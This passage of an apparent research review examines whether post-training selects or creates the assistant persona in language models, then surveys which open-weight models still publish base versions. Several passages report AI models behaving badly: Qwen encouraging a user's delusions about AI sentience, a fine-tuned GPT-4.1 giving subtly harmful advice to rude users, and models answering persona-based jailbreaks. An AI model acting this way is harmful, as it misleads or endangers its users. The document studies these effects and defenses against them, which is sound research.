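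Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The method needs fluent text, so the traits may have formed even earlier. Vectors from early checkpoints also steered the finished Instruct model, although the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the direction at the end of pretraining (1 would mean the same direction). Humour, however, had barely emerged when pretraining ended. Post-training suppressed these traits mostly at the DPO stage.

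*Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports a similar finding for emotion. Simple classifiers that read a model's activations did equally well on base models and their instruction-tuned versions.

These studies show that post-training draws on individual character traits already present in the base model. A base model can have separate directions for humour and sycophancy without having a character that combines them as the Assistant does. The traits also do not shape behaviour on their own. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), even a persona that researchers deliberately trained into a model during pretraining hardly affected its behaviour until post-training.

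### Is there anything besides the Assistant?

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. They ask whether anything in the system other than the Assistant could have goals, and describe a range of answers. On the "operating system" view, the network is neutral and only the characters it runs have goals. On the "shoggoth" view, named after a monster in horror fiction, the network has alien goals of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask. An intermediate possibility is a "router", a simple mechanism, added in post-training, that chooses between characters. It might pick whichever character keeps the user engaged, even if none of the characters has that aim.

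Two observations count against the extreme positions. Given the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without any chat format, Claude Opus 4.6 continued them as part of a programming notebook's file data, as a text predictor would, and showed no sign of hidden goals. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, given the beginning of instructions for making anthrax as plain text, always changed the subject, which a pure predictor would not do.

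The account may also become less accurate as post-training grows. Networks that started from random weights have learned superhuman chess and Go through reinforcement learning alone, so training can produce goal-directed behaviour without drawing on personas. Marks and colleagues saw no sign in 2025 that the account was becoming less predictive, but they think it could.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tried to locate the Assistant among the other characters a model can play, using three post-trained models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they wrote 275 roles, such as gamer, consultant, oracle and hive, and five system prompts for each. They also prepared 240 questions whose answers should depend on the speaker's character, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. Pairing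 every system prompt with every question gave 1,200 answers per role.

A judge model labeled each answer as full role-play, partial role-play in which the answering model still called itself an AI, or no role-play. The researchers discarded the answers without role-play. For each role, they averaged the answering model's activations at a middle layer over all the tokens of the full role-play answers, and did the same separately for the partial ones, so a role could produce two vectors. This gave between 377 and 463 vectors per model.

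They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions, called components, along which a set of points varies most. Four to nineteen components, depending on the model, explained 70% of the variation among the role vectors. The first component has fantastical characters such as bard, ghost and leviathan at one end, and roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant at the other. The researchers measured how closely each role's vector aligned with this component, and these measurements correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models. For the second component, the correlation was 0.89 between Qwen and Llama but below 0.61 between Gemma and either of them.

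The default Assistant lies close to the consultant's end of the first component. On a scale where the most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, it was 0.03 from the nearest end of that component, but between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearest end of each of the next nine. Lu and colleagues therefore interpret the first component as a measure of similarity to the Assistant.

The method may have contributed to this result because it included vectors from partial role-play, in which the model still calls itself an AI. Including them makes similarity to the Assistant a larger source of variation. For later experiments, the researchers defined the Assistant Axis directly as the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average of the full role-play vectors. At the middle layer, this axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component in all three models, so the two methods largely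 agree.

Steering along the axis changes the character the model plays. With a system prompt that made it a debugger, Qwen normally gave its name as Qwen. When the researchers steered it away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering in the same direction made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose. Steering towards the Assistant made the models more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The jailbreaks tested assigned the model a harmful persona and, without steering, drew harmful answers in 65% to 89% of cases.

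Models also moved along the axis without steering. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, they stayed near the Assistant while helping with code or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The user's latest message predicted the model's position fairly well (R² between 0.53 and 0.77). In one long conversation, Qwen encouraged a user's growing delusions about AI sentience. To prevent such drift, the researchers set a lower limit τ on the activation along the axis:

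h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation and v is the axis. The formula leaves h unchanged if its value along v is already above the limit τ, and otherwise raises that value to τ. In Qwen and Llama, this limit cut harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four tests of ability.

Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training moves a model towards one region of persona space but "only loosely tethers" it there. All three models they tested were dense, meaning they use their whole network for every token, and none used a reasoning mode. The large reasoning models that many people now download could be tethered more tightly or more loosely.

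### Steering base models along the axis

Lu and colleagues could test whether the axis exists before post-training only on the models with base versions, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. They first ran the Gemma base model on role-play answers written by its post-trained version and computed role vectors from the base model's activations. The principal components were nearly identical to those of the post-trained model. So the base model already distinguishes the characters when it processes text about them, though this doesn't show which ones it would produce itself.

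In the second experiment, the researchers steered each base model with the axis from its post-trained counterpart. They gave the model openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as" and collected 400 continuations of each opening at every steering strength. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then sorted the continuations by theme.

Steering towards the Assistant made the speakers more likely to have supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant, and less likely to have a religious or spiritual purpose. They also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Gemma's speakers became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's became less creative and less curious.

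This is good evidence for selection, because the direction that separates the Assistant from other characters already represented a helpful human in the base model. According to Lu and colleagues, it became associated with being an AI during post-training. However, the experiment took an axis found in the post-trained models and tested what it does in the base models, so it could not detect anything about the Assistant that lies outside that axis.

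### Recognising its own text

Jack Lindsey, who co-wrote both the persona selection essay and the study of the axis, has also helped to produce some of the best evidence that post-training adds something new. During pretraining, nothing a model outputs affects what it reads next. A model that answers users, by contrast, reads its own words back as it writes, so it could benefit from recognising them. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for signs of such recognition in the entropy of the model's predictions:

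H = −Σ p log p

The sum is over all possible next tokens, and p is the probability of each. Entropy is low when one token has nearly all the probability.

In one experiment, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct read replies to the same 20 prompts, some of its own and some by four other models. Its entropy was clearly lowest on its own replies, whether they appeared in the Assistant's turn, in the user's turn or outside the chat template. Each of the other four models also had its lowest entropy on its own text, which suggests that the result wasn't just due to Llama's replies being easier to predict. The Llama base model showed no such gap. The effect was absent in models with about two billion parameters and largest in those with about seventy billion.

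Llama's base model was given text generated by its post-trained version, so none of the text was its own. The OLMo 3 32B checkpoints allow a fairer test, because each was given text it had generated itself. The base model still showed essentially no effect. After SFT, the effect appeared only in the Assistant's turn. DPO extended it to the user's turn and to plain text, and the final reinforcement learning stage strengthened it.

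Post-trained models also settle on a topic before they begin to write. The researchers asked Llama fifty times to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, then did the same with other open-ended subjects. For every subject, the post-trained model's choices were far more concentrated than the base model's. G. and Lindsey describe the overall change as a shift from simulating a character to enacting it.

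The mechanism may be partly old, though. G. and Lindsey measured how a model's entropy changes after it reads one more token, whose surprise S is −log p:

ΔH / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + b

In both the base and the post-trained model, a token that was more surprising than expected raised the entropy, and a less surprising one lowered it. The sensitivity a was similar in both. The constant b was near zero for the base model and for the post-trained model reading web text. For the post-trained model in the chat format, b was strongly negative, so entropy fell even after a token exactly as surprising as expected. Post-training may start a chain reaction by making the model more confident in the Assistant's turn, so that it meets fewer surprises there and its entropy falls further. If so, self-recognition would be a new behaviour that grew out of a mechanism from pretraining.

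### The Assistant behind other personas

The selection view also suggests that the Assistant is one character among many, even if it is the default. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) reports that the Assistant has a special role. G. had Llama 3.1 70B Instruct write one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles under each of 22 personas. The model then judged, under each persona and as the plain Assistant, whether it had written a given summary. As the Assistant, it gave a probability of 0.89 to having written the librarian's summaries and 0.05 to having written the pirate's.

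When the judge was itself a distinctive persona, such as a dragon or Shakespeare, it tended to claim a text if its own entropy on the text was lower than the Assistant's would have been. G. also tried every other persona as the standard of comparison. For seven of the eight most distinctive judges, the Assistant was among the three of 23 candidates that best predicted the judge's claims. These are correlations in a single model, and G. created every persona by adding a system prompt to a post-trained Assistant, so some dependence on the Assistant is unsurprising.

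Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, found related evidence inside the post-trained Gemma 3 4B. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They compared the default Assistant with four role-play personas (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and with characters in stories the model wrote.

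The role-play personas kept many of the Assistant's features. A feature that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and for all four personas, including the dog. An early-layer feature associated with being an artificial system was active in 47% to 99% of samples, depending on the persona. Assistant features like these were almost absent from the stories, with a few exceptions in the early layers. In role-play, the model also used a more immersive writing style, which the default Assistant seldom used. Gemma thus seems to play a dog by adding dog features to the Assistant, but it can write a story about a dog without the Assistant's traits.

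Danilov and colleagues did not compare Gemma with its base model, so their results do not show that post-training created these features. Other work that Marks and colleagues cite found that under 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. Many of these related to refusals, questions about the model's emotions or chat-template tokens. If this is right, post-training creates few features, though they affect every conversation.

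### Habits from stories

*Story Imprinting* (2026) shows that it is easy to give the Assistant a habit that no character from pretraining has, which should be difficult if training could only choose among those characters. The researchers fine-tuned Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 on 8,000 short stories about people. Half of the stories had a helpful character and half had a dismissive one. In some stories, another character told this character not to do something. The helpful characters then abruptly began to talk about bees, and the dismissive ones about crows. None of the stories mentioned an AI assistant.

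After this training, the researchers told the model in ordinary chats not to do something. It responded with the helpful character's animal in about half of the conversations and with the dismissive character's animal in about a tenth. These figures average over versions with the animals swapped, so a general preference for bees doesn't explain the difference.

Harmful habits also transferred. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on 6,000 stories, 100 of which featured a helper who gave subtly harmful advice after being insulted. When users became rude, it gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations, compared with 0.9% for a model trained only on benign stories. It never did so when users stayed polite. Unspoken preferences transferred too. Kimi K2.6 chose spreadsheet tasks over emotional support 66% of the time if the helper's body language in the stories suggested that it liked spreadsheets,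 and 16% of the time if it suggested that it disliked them.

*Story Imprinting* concludes that these results complicate the persona selection model. Stories about other people are not direct evidence about the Assistant, and it is hard to think of a character in the pretraining data who responds to a prohibition by talking about bees.

Another part of the results fits selection better. The Assistant took on more habits from characters who resembled it, and a system prompt that made the model dismissive switched it to the dismissive character's animal. When the researchers fine-tuned DeepSeek V3.1 Base on the same stories and gave it a persona through sample dialogues, they found largely the same pattern, so the effect doesn't depend on post-training. The resemblance could even be unintended. GPT-4.1 picked up habits about 50% of the time from characters with branded mugs or diplomas from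 elite universities, and about 22% of the time from otherwise identical characters with less prestigious mugs or diplomas. Apparently a model represents the Assistant as similar to certain kinds of people, and training can attach arbitrary new behaviour to those kinds. The effect may be weaker in a real training run, because transfer in the base model fell substantially when the researchers mixed the stories with more ordinary text.

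Much of this fits the account of Marks and colleagues, who say that post-training refines a persona as well as selecting it, and can teach new abilities. But the more that "refining" covers, the less the theory rules out. A stricter version would hold that fine-tuning only reweights the base model's existing hypotheses, which they consider somewhat too strong. The evidence suggests that the Assistant's traits and its likeness to helpful professionals were selected from pretraining, while self-recognition and the arbitrary habits were created afterwards, even if both build on older mechanisms.

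### What to expect from downloaded weights

If post-training mainly selects a persona from pretraining, the Assistant in a downloaded model is a default, and other characters remain available through a prompt, through steering or by leaving out the chat template. Further training provides new evidence about who is speaking, so a small dataset could replace the character, and would tend to replace it as a whole. Training the model on one narrow habit could also give it the temperament that usually accompanies that habit, as happened with models fine-tuned on insecure code.

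If post-training mostly creates the Assistant, further training should change it piece by piece. A model trained to speak like a pirate would use a pirate's vocabulary but might still validate its users' feelings and recognise its own text. The model could adopt other personas, but mostly as variations on the Assistant. It also wouldn't be a neutral predictor outside the Assistant's turn. Marks and colleagues' coin-flip test on Claude Sonnet 4.5 supports this, since the Assistant's preferences influenced predictions of the user's words.

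The existing results partly support both predictions. Qwen stopped calling itself Qwen under moderate steering, but the GPT-4.1 model that learned to sabotage rude users remained helpful to everyone else. A more decisive test would be to train a post-trained model on a character with no assistant-like traits, remove any system prompt, and check whether the features that Danilov and colleagues found are still active. If the assistant persona was selected from pretraining, those features should be inactive once the old character is gone. If it was created afterwards, many should still be active.

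## Which open-weight models still come with a base version?

Researchers need a model's base version to see what post-training changed. Until the end of 2024, developers usually published both versions. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 in three sizes, each as a base model and a chat model. Mistral AI did the same with Mistral 7B two months later, and Meta did so again with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, including the largest version, with 405 billion parameters. Early exceptions included Microsoft's small Phi-3 models, released in April 2024 only in instruction-tuned form, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, released without a base model in December 2024.

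Users can't tell from a model's plain name, without a suffix, whether the download is a base model or an assistant. Meta uses the plain name for the base model, as in Llama-3.1-70B, and adds "Instruct" for the post-trained one. Alibaba's Qwen team used to do the same, but since Qwen3 it has used the plain name for the post-trained model and added "Base" for the base model, if there is one. DeepSeek and Tencent also use the plain name for the post-trained model, while Google still uses it for the base model in Gemma 4.

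### Major releases from 2025 to December 2026

Most developers publish their weights on the website Hugging Face, where each version of a model has its own page, called a repository. The table lists the base version's repository if there is one, and otherwise the post-trained model's. Many of the larger models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The name Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for example, means that the model has 35 billion parameters in total and uses 3 billion for each token. The table gives total parameter counts.

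| Release | Date | Parameters | Base published? | Repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | Mar 2025 | 1B to 27B | Yes | `google/gemma-3-27b-pt` |
| Llama 4 | Apr 2025 | 109B, 400B | Yes | `meta-llama/Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E` |
| Qwen3, six smaller sizes | Apr 2025 | 0.6B to 30B | Yes | `Qwen/Qwen3-14B-Base` |
| Qwen3, two largest sizes | Apr 2025 | 32B, 235B | No | `Qwen/Qwen3-32B` |
| Kimi K2 | Jul 2025 | 1T | Yes | `moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Base` |
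| GLM-4.5 | Jul 2025 | 355B | Yes | `zai-org/GLM-4.5-Base` |
| Hunyuan, small models | Jul 2025 | 0.5B to 7B | Yes | `tencent/Hunyuan-4B-Pretrain` |
| gpt-oss | Aug 2025 | 21B, 117B | No | `openai/gpt-oss-120b` |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Aug 2025 | 671B | Yes | `deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3.1-Base` |
| Olmo 3 | Nov 2025 | 7B, 32B | Yes | `allenai/Olmo-3-1125-32B` |
| Mistral Large 3 | Dec 2025 | 675B | Yes | `mistralai/Mistral-Large-3-675B-Base-2512` |
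| Nemotron 3 Nano | Dec 2025 | 30B | Yes | `nvidia/NVIDIA-Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B-Base-BF16` |
| EuroLLM-22B | Dec 2025 | 22B | Yes | `utter-project/EuroLLM-22B-2512` |
| Trinity Large | Jan 2026 | 400B | Yes | `arcee-ai/Trinity-Large-TrueBase` |
| Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | 1T | No | `moonshotai/Kimi-K2.5` |
| GLM-5 | Feb 2026 | 744B | No | `zai-org/GLM-5` |
| Qwen3.5, flagship and 27B | Feb 2026 | 27B, 397B | No | `Qwen/Qwen3.5-397B-A17B` |
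| Qwen3.5, other sizes | Feb–Mar 2026 | 2B, 9B, 35B | Yes | `Qwen/Qwen3.5-9B-Base` |
| Gemma 4 | Apr 2026 | up to 31B | Yes | `google/gemma-4-31B` |
| Qwen3.6 | Apr 2026 | 27B, 35B | No | `Qwen/Qwen3.6-27B` |
| Kimi K2.6 | Apr 2026 | 1T | No | `moonshotai/Kimi-K2.6` |
| Hy3 preview | Apr 2026 | 299B | Yes | `tencent/Hy3-preview-Base` |
| DeepSeek V4 | Apr 2026 | 284B, 1.6T | Yes | `deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base` |
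| GLM-5.2 | Jun 2026 | 753B | No | `zai-org/GLM-5.2` |
| Kimi K3 | Jul 2026 | 2.8T | No | `moonshotai/Kimi-K3` |
| Qwen3.8 | Aug 2026 | 27B, 2.4T | No | `Qwen/Qwen3.8-27B` |
| Hy4 preview | Aug 2026 | 770B | No | `tencent/Hy4-preview` |
| GLM-5.3 | Aug 2026 | 753B | No | `zai-org/GLM-5.3` |
| K2 Horizon | Sep 2026 | 0.9B to 375B | Promised | `IFM/K2-Horizon-375B-A23B` |
| Beam 1.0 | Oct 2026 | 501B | No | Reflection AI's page for Beam |
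| Apertus 1.5 | 2026 | 8B, 70B | Yes | `swiss-ai/Apertus-v1.5-70B-base` |
| Prelude 9B | Dec 2026 | 9B | Yes | `openeurollm/prelude` |

Several companies stopped publishing base versions partway through this period. Moonshot AI published one for Kimi K2, but its list of models from spring 2026 has none for K2.5 or K2.6. Z.ai, the international brand of the Chinese company Zhipu, published a base version of GLM-4.5 but released GLM-5 without one.

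Tencent stopped releasing base versions later. The *Hunyuan-4B-Pretrain* (2025) page lists four small models, each in pretrained and instruct versions. The *Hy3 preview* collection, from April 2026, still includes both a 299-billion-parameter model and its base. In August 2026, the *Hy4 Preview* page offered only an instruct model and a compressed copy of it.

Other developers have started publishing base models or never stopped. In January 2026, the American startup Arcee AI published two base versions of Trinity Large, one of them called TrueBase. Arcee later built a reasoning model in the same line and promoted it as the strongest open model from outside China, according to Data Phoenix's *Arcee AI releases Trinity-Large-Thinking, a very capable open-weights reasoning model*. Google and DeepSeek have published base models for successive generations.

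### The missing Qwen3-32B base

Qwen3's developer published base versions of some models in the family and withheld others. The 32B model, the largest dense one, had no base, and people who wanted to train it further soon noticed. About nine months after the release, six of the 38 discussion threads listed on the model's Hugging Face page were requests for a base. A user opened the first, titled "Base Model?", within days of the release. Another opened the latest about six months later and asked three times, in capital letters, when the base would come out.

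These six threads drew 55 reactions from other users. The two threads with the most reactions on the whole list (16 and 12) are both requests for a base version. This is good evidence of persistent demand, but from a small group. The same people may have reacted to several threads, and people who read a model's discussion page are more likely than most users to want to train it.

Alibaba's Qwen team released eight sizes of Qwen3.5 between 16 February and 2 March 2026. On the model pages for the 9B and 2B bases, Qwen describes them as "pre-trained only" and recommends them for further training. HackerNoon also describes a published base for the 35B model. The repositories for the 27B model and the 397B flagship hold post-trained weights. Size alone doesn't explain this choice, since the 35B model got a base and the smaller 27B model did not. But the 27B model needs more computing power, because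 the 35B model activates only 3 billion parameters per token.

Many users don't know which bases exist. In the thread "Base model, PLEASE!!!" on Qwen's page for Qwen3.8-27B, one person replied that the base was Qwen3.5-27B-Base. When asked where to download it, they checked and found that Qwen had released a base for the 9B model but not for the 27B. By November 2026, the most recent threads on the page included no request for a base, but users were asking for other sizes. The most popular of these requests, for a 35B version, had 12 reactions. Most people who run the model evidently want an assistant that fits their hardware.

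### Models with no published base

Some models' base versions have never been available to outsiders. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 only in post-trained form, and since GPT-2 in 2019 it had published no language model weights that could have served as a starting point.

Reflection AI's Beam is a more recent example. FutureSearch dates the release of its weights, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, to 16 October 2026. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes* that the company published the standard model, several compressed versions, a small "drafter" model that speeds up generation, and code for customising Beam and measuring how the changes affect its abilities and safeguards. This is a generous release for a company that wants to adapt an assistant, but it doesn't include the model from before post-training, so anyone who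 follows the recipes starts from Reflection's assistant.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has no published base either. Moonshot released the model's weights on 27 July as a 1.56-terabyte download (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). According to the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the company used quantisation-aware training from supervised fine-tuning onwards, so that the model learned to work with weights rounded to four bits. Post-training therefore changed the base weights and also adapted them to this rounding.

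An older base model can't substitute for a K3 base, because K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters to K2's one trillion and uses a new architecture. The published base of GLM-4.5 also differs too much from GLM-5 to serve as its base. The model card, *GLM-5*, reports that the parameter count rose from 355 billion in GLM-4.5 to 744 billion, and the pretraining data from 23 trillion tokens to 28.5 trillion. Similarly, Tencent lists Hy4 preview at 770 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the Hy3 base.

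### Models that may rest on an older base

A model released without a base version may still have been trained from a base that is already public. Meta released Llama 3.3 70B without a base, but the model has the same architecture and size as Llama 3.1 70B, whose base Meta had published five months earlier. Meta probably applied new post-training to that base. Lu and colleagues relied on this relationship when they used an axis from Llama 3.3 70B to steer the base of Llama 3.1 70B.

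DeepSeek's updates to V4 may be another case. In April 2026, DeepSeek published V4-Flash and V4-Pro, each with a base. The model card *GLM-5.3* includes scores for a later version called DeepSeek-V4 Pro-0813. The name suggests an August update of the same model, in which case V4-Pro-Base is probably its base too. But DeepSeek can't have made V4.1 Flash just by post-training V4-Flash-Base again, because Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* gives V4.1 Flash 552 billion parameters, while V4-Flash has 284 billion.

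Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has the same total and active parameter counts as Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, so it may be built on the published Qwen3.5 base. Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.8-27B are the same size as Qwen3.5-27B, but Qwen did not publish that base. Matching sizes are only weak evidence of a shared base, because a developer can continue pretraining without changing a model's size.

Kimi-K2-Base is about the same size as Kimi K2.5, but it is not the model that Moonshot post-trained to make K2.5. According to NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.5* page, Moonshot first continued pretraining Kimi-K2-Base on about 15 trillion tokens of images and text, roughly as much data as K2 itself had seen. A difference in personality between the two models could therefore come from the new pretraining data or from post-training.

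Comparing the two sets of weights can give further evidence of whether a post-trained model came from the released base. Post-training usually changes weights in much smaller steps than pretraining, so a post-trained model's weights should stay close to those of its true base. The comparison is harder for DeepSeek V4 because the two versions are rounded differently. According to DeepSeek's model card, the base stores its weights mostly in eight bits, while the post-trained version stores its experts, which make up most of the model, in four. Some of the difference between the files would therefore come only from the change of format.

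The format also affects the model sizes shown on Hugging Face. Hugging Face lists V4-Pro-Base at 1.6 trillion parameters and V4-Pro at 862 billion, although DeepSeek reports the same parameter count for both. The site probably counts two four-bit weights stored in one byte as a single parameter. Someone comparing only the displayed sizes might wrongly conclude that the models are unrelated.

### Several assistants on one unpublished base

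According to its model card, GLM-5.3 uses the same base as GLM-5.2, and every gain comes from post-training. SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2* page dates that model's repository to 16 June 2026. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reported the launch of GLM-5.3 on 17 August, with the weights to follow two weeks later after further safety tests.

Two months of additional work on the same base raised the score on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, from 46.2 to 66.9. The score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit security flaws, rose from 24.4 to 54.4. Z.ai says these cyber abilities grew faster than it had expected as it scaled up post-training.

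Because GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base, outsiders can compare them to study the effect of the newer post-training. But they can't tell which of the models' shared traits come from post-training and which from pretraining. If both models give an unusually cautious answer, for instance, outsiders can't tell whether the base would have been cautious too.

Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro may be a similar pair. The total and active parameter counts that Artificial Analysis lists for K3.1 Pro match K3's. But Moonshot could have done more pretraining between the two, as it did before K2.5, so they don't necessarily share a base.

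When several assistants share a base model, counting the releases without a published base overstates how many base models are missing. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, for example, share a base, so if Z.ai published it, researchers would have the starting point for both.

### Developers who publish every stage

A few projects publish the base model along with the steps before and after it. Olmo 3 is the best known, and its separate checkpoints allowed Nguyen to trace a preference to DPO. Particle News' *Allen Institute for AI Releases Olmo 3 With Full Model Flow Transparency* reports the institute's claim that the Think model achieved competitive results with about a sixth of the training tokens used for models like Qwen3.

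Apertus, a project led by the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre CSCS, offers a similar series. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) explains that the team started from the Apertus 1.0 models and continued pretraining on 4 trillion tokens for the 8B model and 2 trillion for the 70B. The 8B model has separate repositories for the base and for the results of SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final stage of training on the project's published charter. The team left out that final stage for the 70B model. Apertus ran reinforcement learning before DPO, whereas Olmo 3 ran it afterwards, so researchers can compare the two projects to check whether an apparent effect of DPO depends on the order. The team also published its training data, preference pairs and code.

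Marin, a project that develops models in public, released Snowball in October 2026, with 67 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) describes more than a hundred post-trained versions of Snowball, each with a record of its data, code and design decisions. Fourteen of them are ancestors or intermediate steps of the released version, v0.1. Making v0.1 also involved merging the weights of several models. A released post-trained model can therefore be one of many related versions. The announcement discusses the base model's test results but links directly only to v0.1.

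OpenEuroLLM has documented the pretraining of Prelude 9B in detail, but the model has no assistant version yet. Each checkpoint published during training comes with sample continuations of four incomplete sentences in 36 languages. One of the four is the customary opening of a fairy tale in each language. The developers call the samples a quick check that the model writes coherent text, not a measure of its ability, but readers can also use them to see how the base model changes during pretraining.

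Other European projects publish base models without documenting every stage as fully. EuroLLM (2025) released a pretrained and a post-trained version of its 22B model. Tilde, a language technology company, released TildeOpen, a base model of about 30 billion parameters for Nordic and Eastern European languages.

A model can be announced as "fully open" before its base version is available. In September 2026, MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, announced six K2 Horizon models (unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2) and called them the largest fully open release in history (MBZUAI, 2026). But according to the *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8* page from the university's Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), only the final checkpoint of the largest model has been released, and the intermediate ones will follow.

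### How far the fully open models trail

The fully open models are mostly much smaller than the leading open-weight ones. Kimi K3 has about 300 times as many parameters as Prelude and 40 times as many as the larger Apertus. K2 Horizon is closer in size, with 375 billion parameters, but K3 is still more than seven times as large.

They are also less capable. In November 2026, the independent AI testing company Artificial Analysis scored Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46 on its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests, and K2 Horizon's flagship at 18. Qwen3.8-27B scored 20 with about a fourteenth of K2 Horizon's parameters. Beam, which is about a third larger than K2 Horizon and has no published base version, also scored 18, so full openness is not the only possible reason for a low score.

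The gap looks smaller in the developer's own comparison. IFM reports that the flagship scored 70.2 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work in a computer terminal, while GLM-5.2 scored 77.9 and MiniMax-M3 scored 65.2. On GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, K2 Horizon trails GLM-5.2 by about two points. Both tests are older and easier than many in the Intelligence Index, and GLM-5.3 had already replaced GLM-5.2 when K2 Horizon came out.

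Among mid-sized models, the difference depends strongly on the task. IFM's *K2 Horizon 32B GGUF* page compares an early version of its fully open 32B model with Qwen3.8-27B. The IFM model scores 82.3 on GPQA Diamond, not far below Qwen's 90.5, but only 36.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where Qwen scores 79.8. Developers now do a great deal of reinforcement learning for tasks like long terminal sessions. The result is consistent with fully open projects trailing more in post-training than in pretraining, though two benchmarks can't establish this. One obstacle, according to Feuer, is that very little good data for reinforcement learning is public, while companies can buy it privately.

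Feuer estimates that Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size and about level with gpt-oss. In Marin's comparison, Snowball ranked slightly better than gpt-oss on average (8.13 against 8.93, where lower is better), but the difference was well within the margin of error. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on an earlier fully open model from the makers of K2 Horizon, claims that the model approached the performance of Qwen3-235B, released about seven months earlier. Both estimates come from the models' developers, but they suggest a delay of roughly a year or somewhat less.

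### How many bases have disappeared, and how good are those that remain?

In the table, eleven of the thirteen entries for 2025 have a published base, compared with seven of the nineteen for 2026. K2 Horizon's base has been promised but not yet published. These proportions are only a rough guide, because the table is a selection of well-known releases and includes several updates from the same few companies.

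The change is clearest among large models. Among entries that include a model of at least 200 billion parameters, five of six came with a base in 2025. In 2026, excluding K2 Horizon, three of thirteen did: Trinity Large, Hy3 preview and DeepSeek V4. The other ten account for at most nine missing base models, because GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share one. None of the large models in the table released after April has a published base, although InclusionAI did publish one for its Ling-3.0. Bases are still common among models that run on a single powerful computer, including Gemma 4 and the smaller Qwen3.5 models.

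The loss of base versions came later when measured by capability. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro at the top of the open-weight models in April, with 54 points each on the version of the index used at the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose base anyone could download, was two points behind. In August, Z.ai's own comparison put the V4 Pro update within half a point of Kimi K3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (87.9 against 88.3), but about five points behind on DeepSWE. If that update is built on V4-Pro-Base, an assistant close to the best that anyone could download still had a published base in August.

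By November, newer models had taken the lead. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, followed by Tencent's Hy4 at 35, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 33 and GLM-5.3 at 32. Moonshot, Tencent and Z.ai had released K3, Hy4 preview and GLM-5.3 without base versions, and DeepSeek's smaller V4 base was too small to be the starting point for V4.1 Flash. Researchers who want a large base can still use V4-Pro-Base, which is about half a year older than these models.

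The base itself is not necessarily far behind. GLM-5.3 gained more than 20 points on DeepSWE without any change to its base, so differences between finished assistants are weak evidence about their base models. DeepSeek's card also gives scores for V4-Pro's base. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of factual recall, the base scored 55.2 after reading 25 worked examples, while the post-trained model scored 57.9 at its highest reasoning effort and 45.0 with reasoning switched off. On MMLU-Pro, whose questions need more reasoning, the base scored 73.5 and the post-trained model 87.5 at its highest effort. The prompts differ, so the comparison is rough, but most of V4-Pro's factual knowledge seems to be present in the published base. Nobody outside the companies can make the same comparison for Kimi K3, Hy4 preview or GLM-5.3.

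## Why do developers withhold base models, and why do some release them?

Most developers that withhold base models haven't said why. Moonshot, Z.ai and Tencent all stopped publishing them during 2025 and 2026, apparently without giving a reason. The explanations that exist are mostly short replies to users on Hugging Face. Other plausible reasons are only inferred. Few people may want base models, rivals could profit from them, supporting them may take too much work, or the developer may have no clean one to publish.

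### What developers have told users

Microsoft has given the clearest reason for withholding a base model. In *Base model*, a user called mrfakename asked whether the company would release the base of its Phi-4 model. Someone from Microsoft replied that "safety guidelines" made this difficult because a model without post-training "can say unwanted things", and added that the company had no final plans but was trying.

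In other replies, developers gave no reason for withholding the base model. Microsoft told edmond, in *Base model*, that it was not planning to release the base of Phi-3 "at this point". LG AI Research, a South Korean laboratory, told deltanym, in *Base model*, that it had decided after "internal discussions" to release only the instruct models, but would try to take the request into account next time. The Chinese company MiniMax told ehartford, in *base model*, that it currently had no plan to release one.

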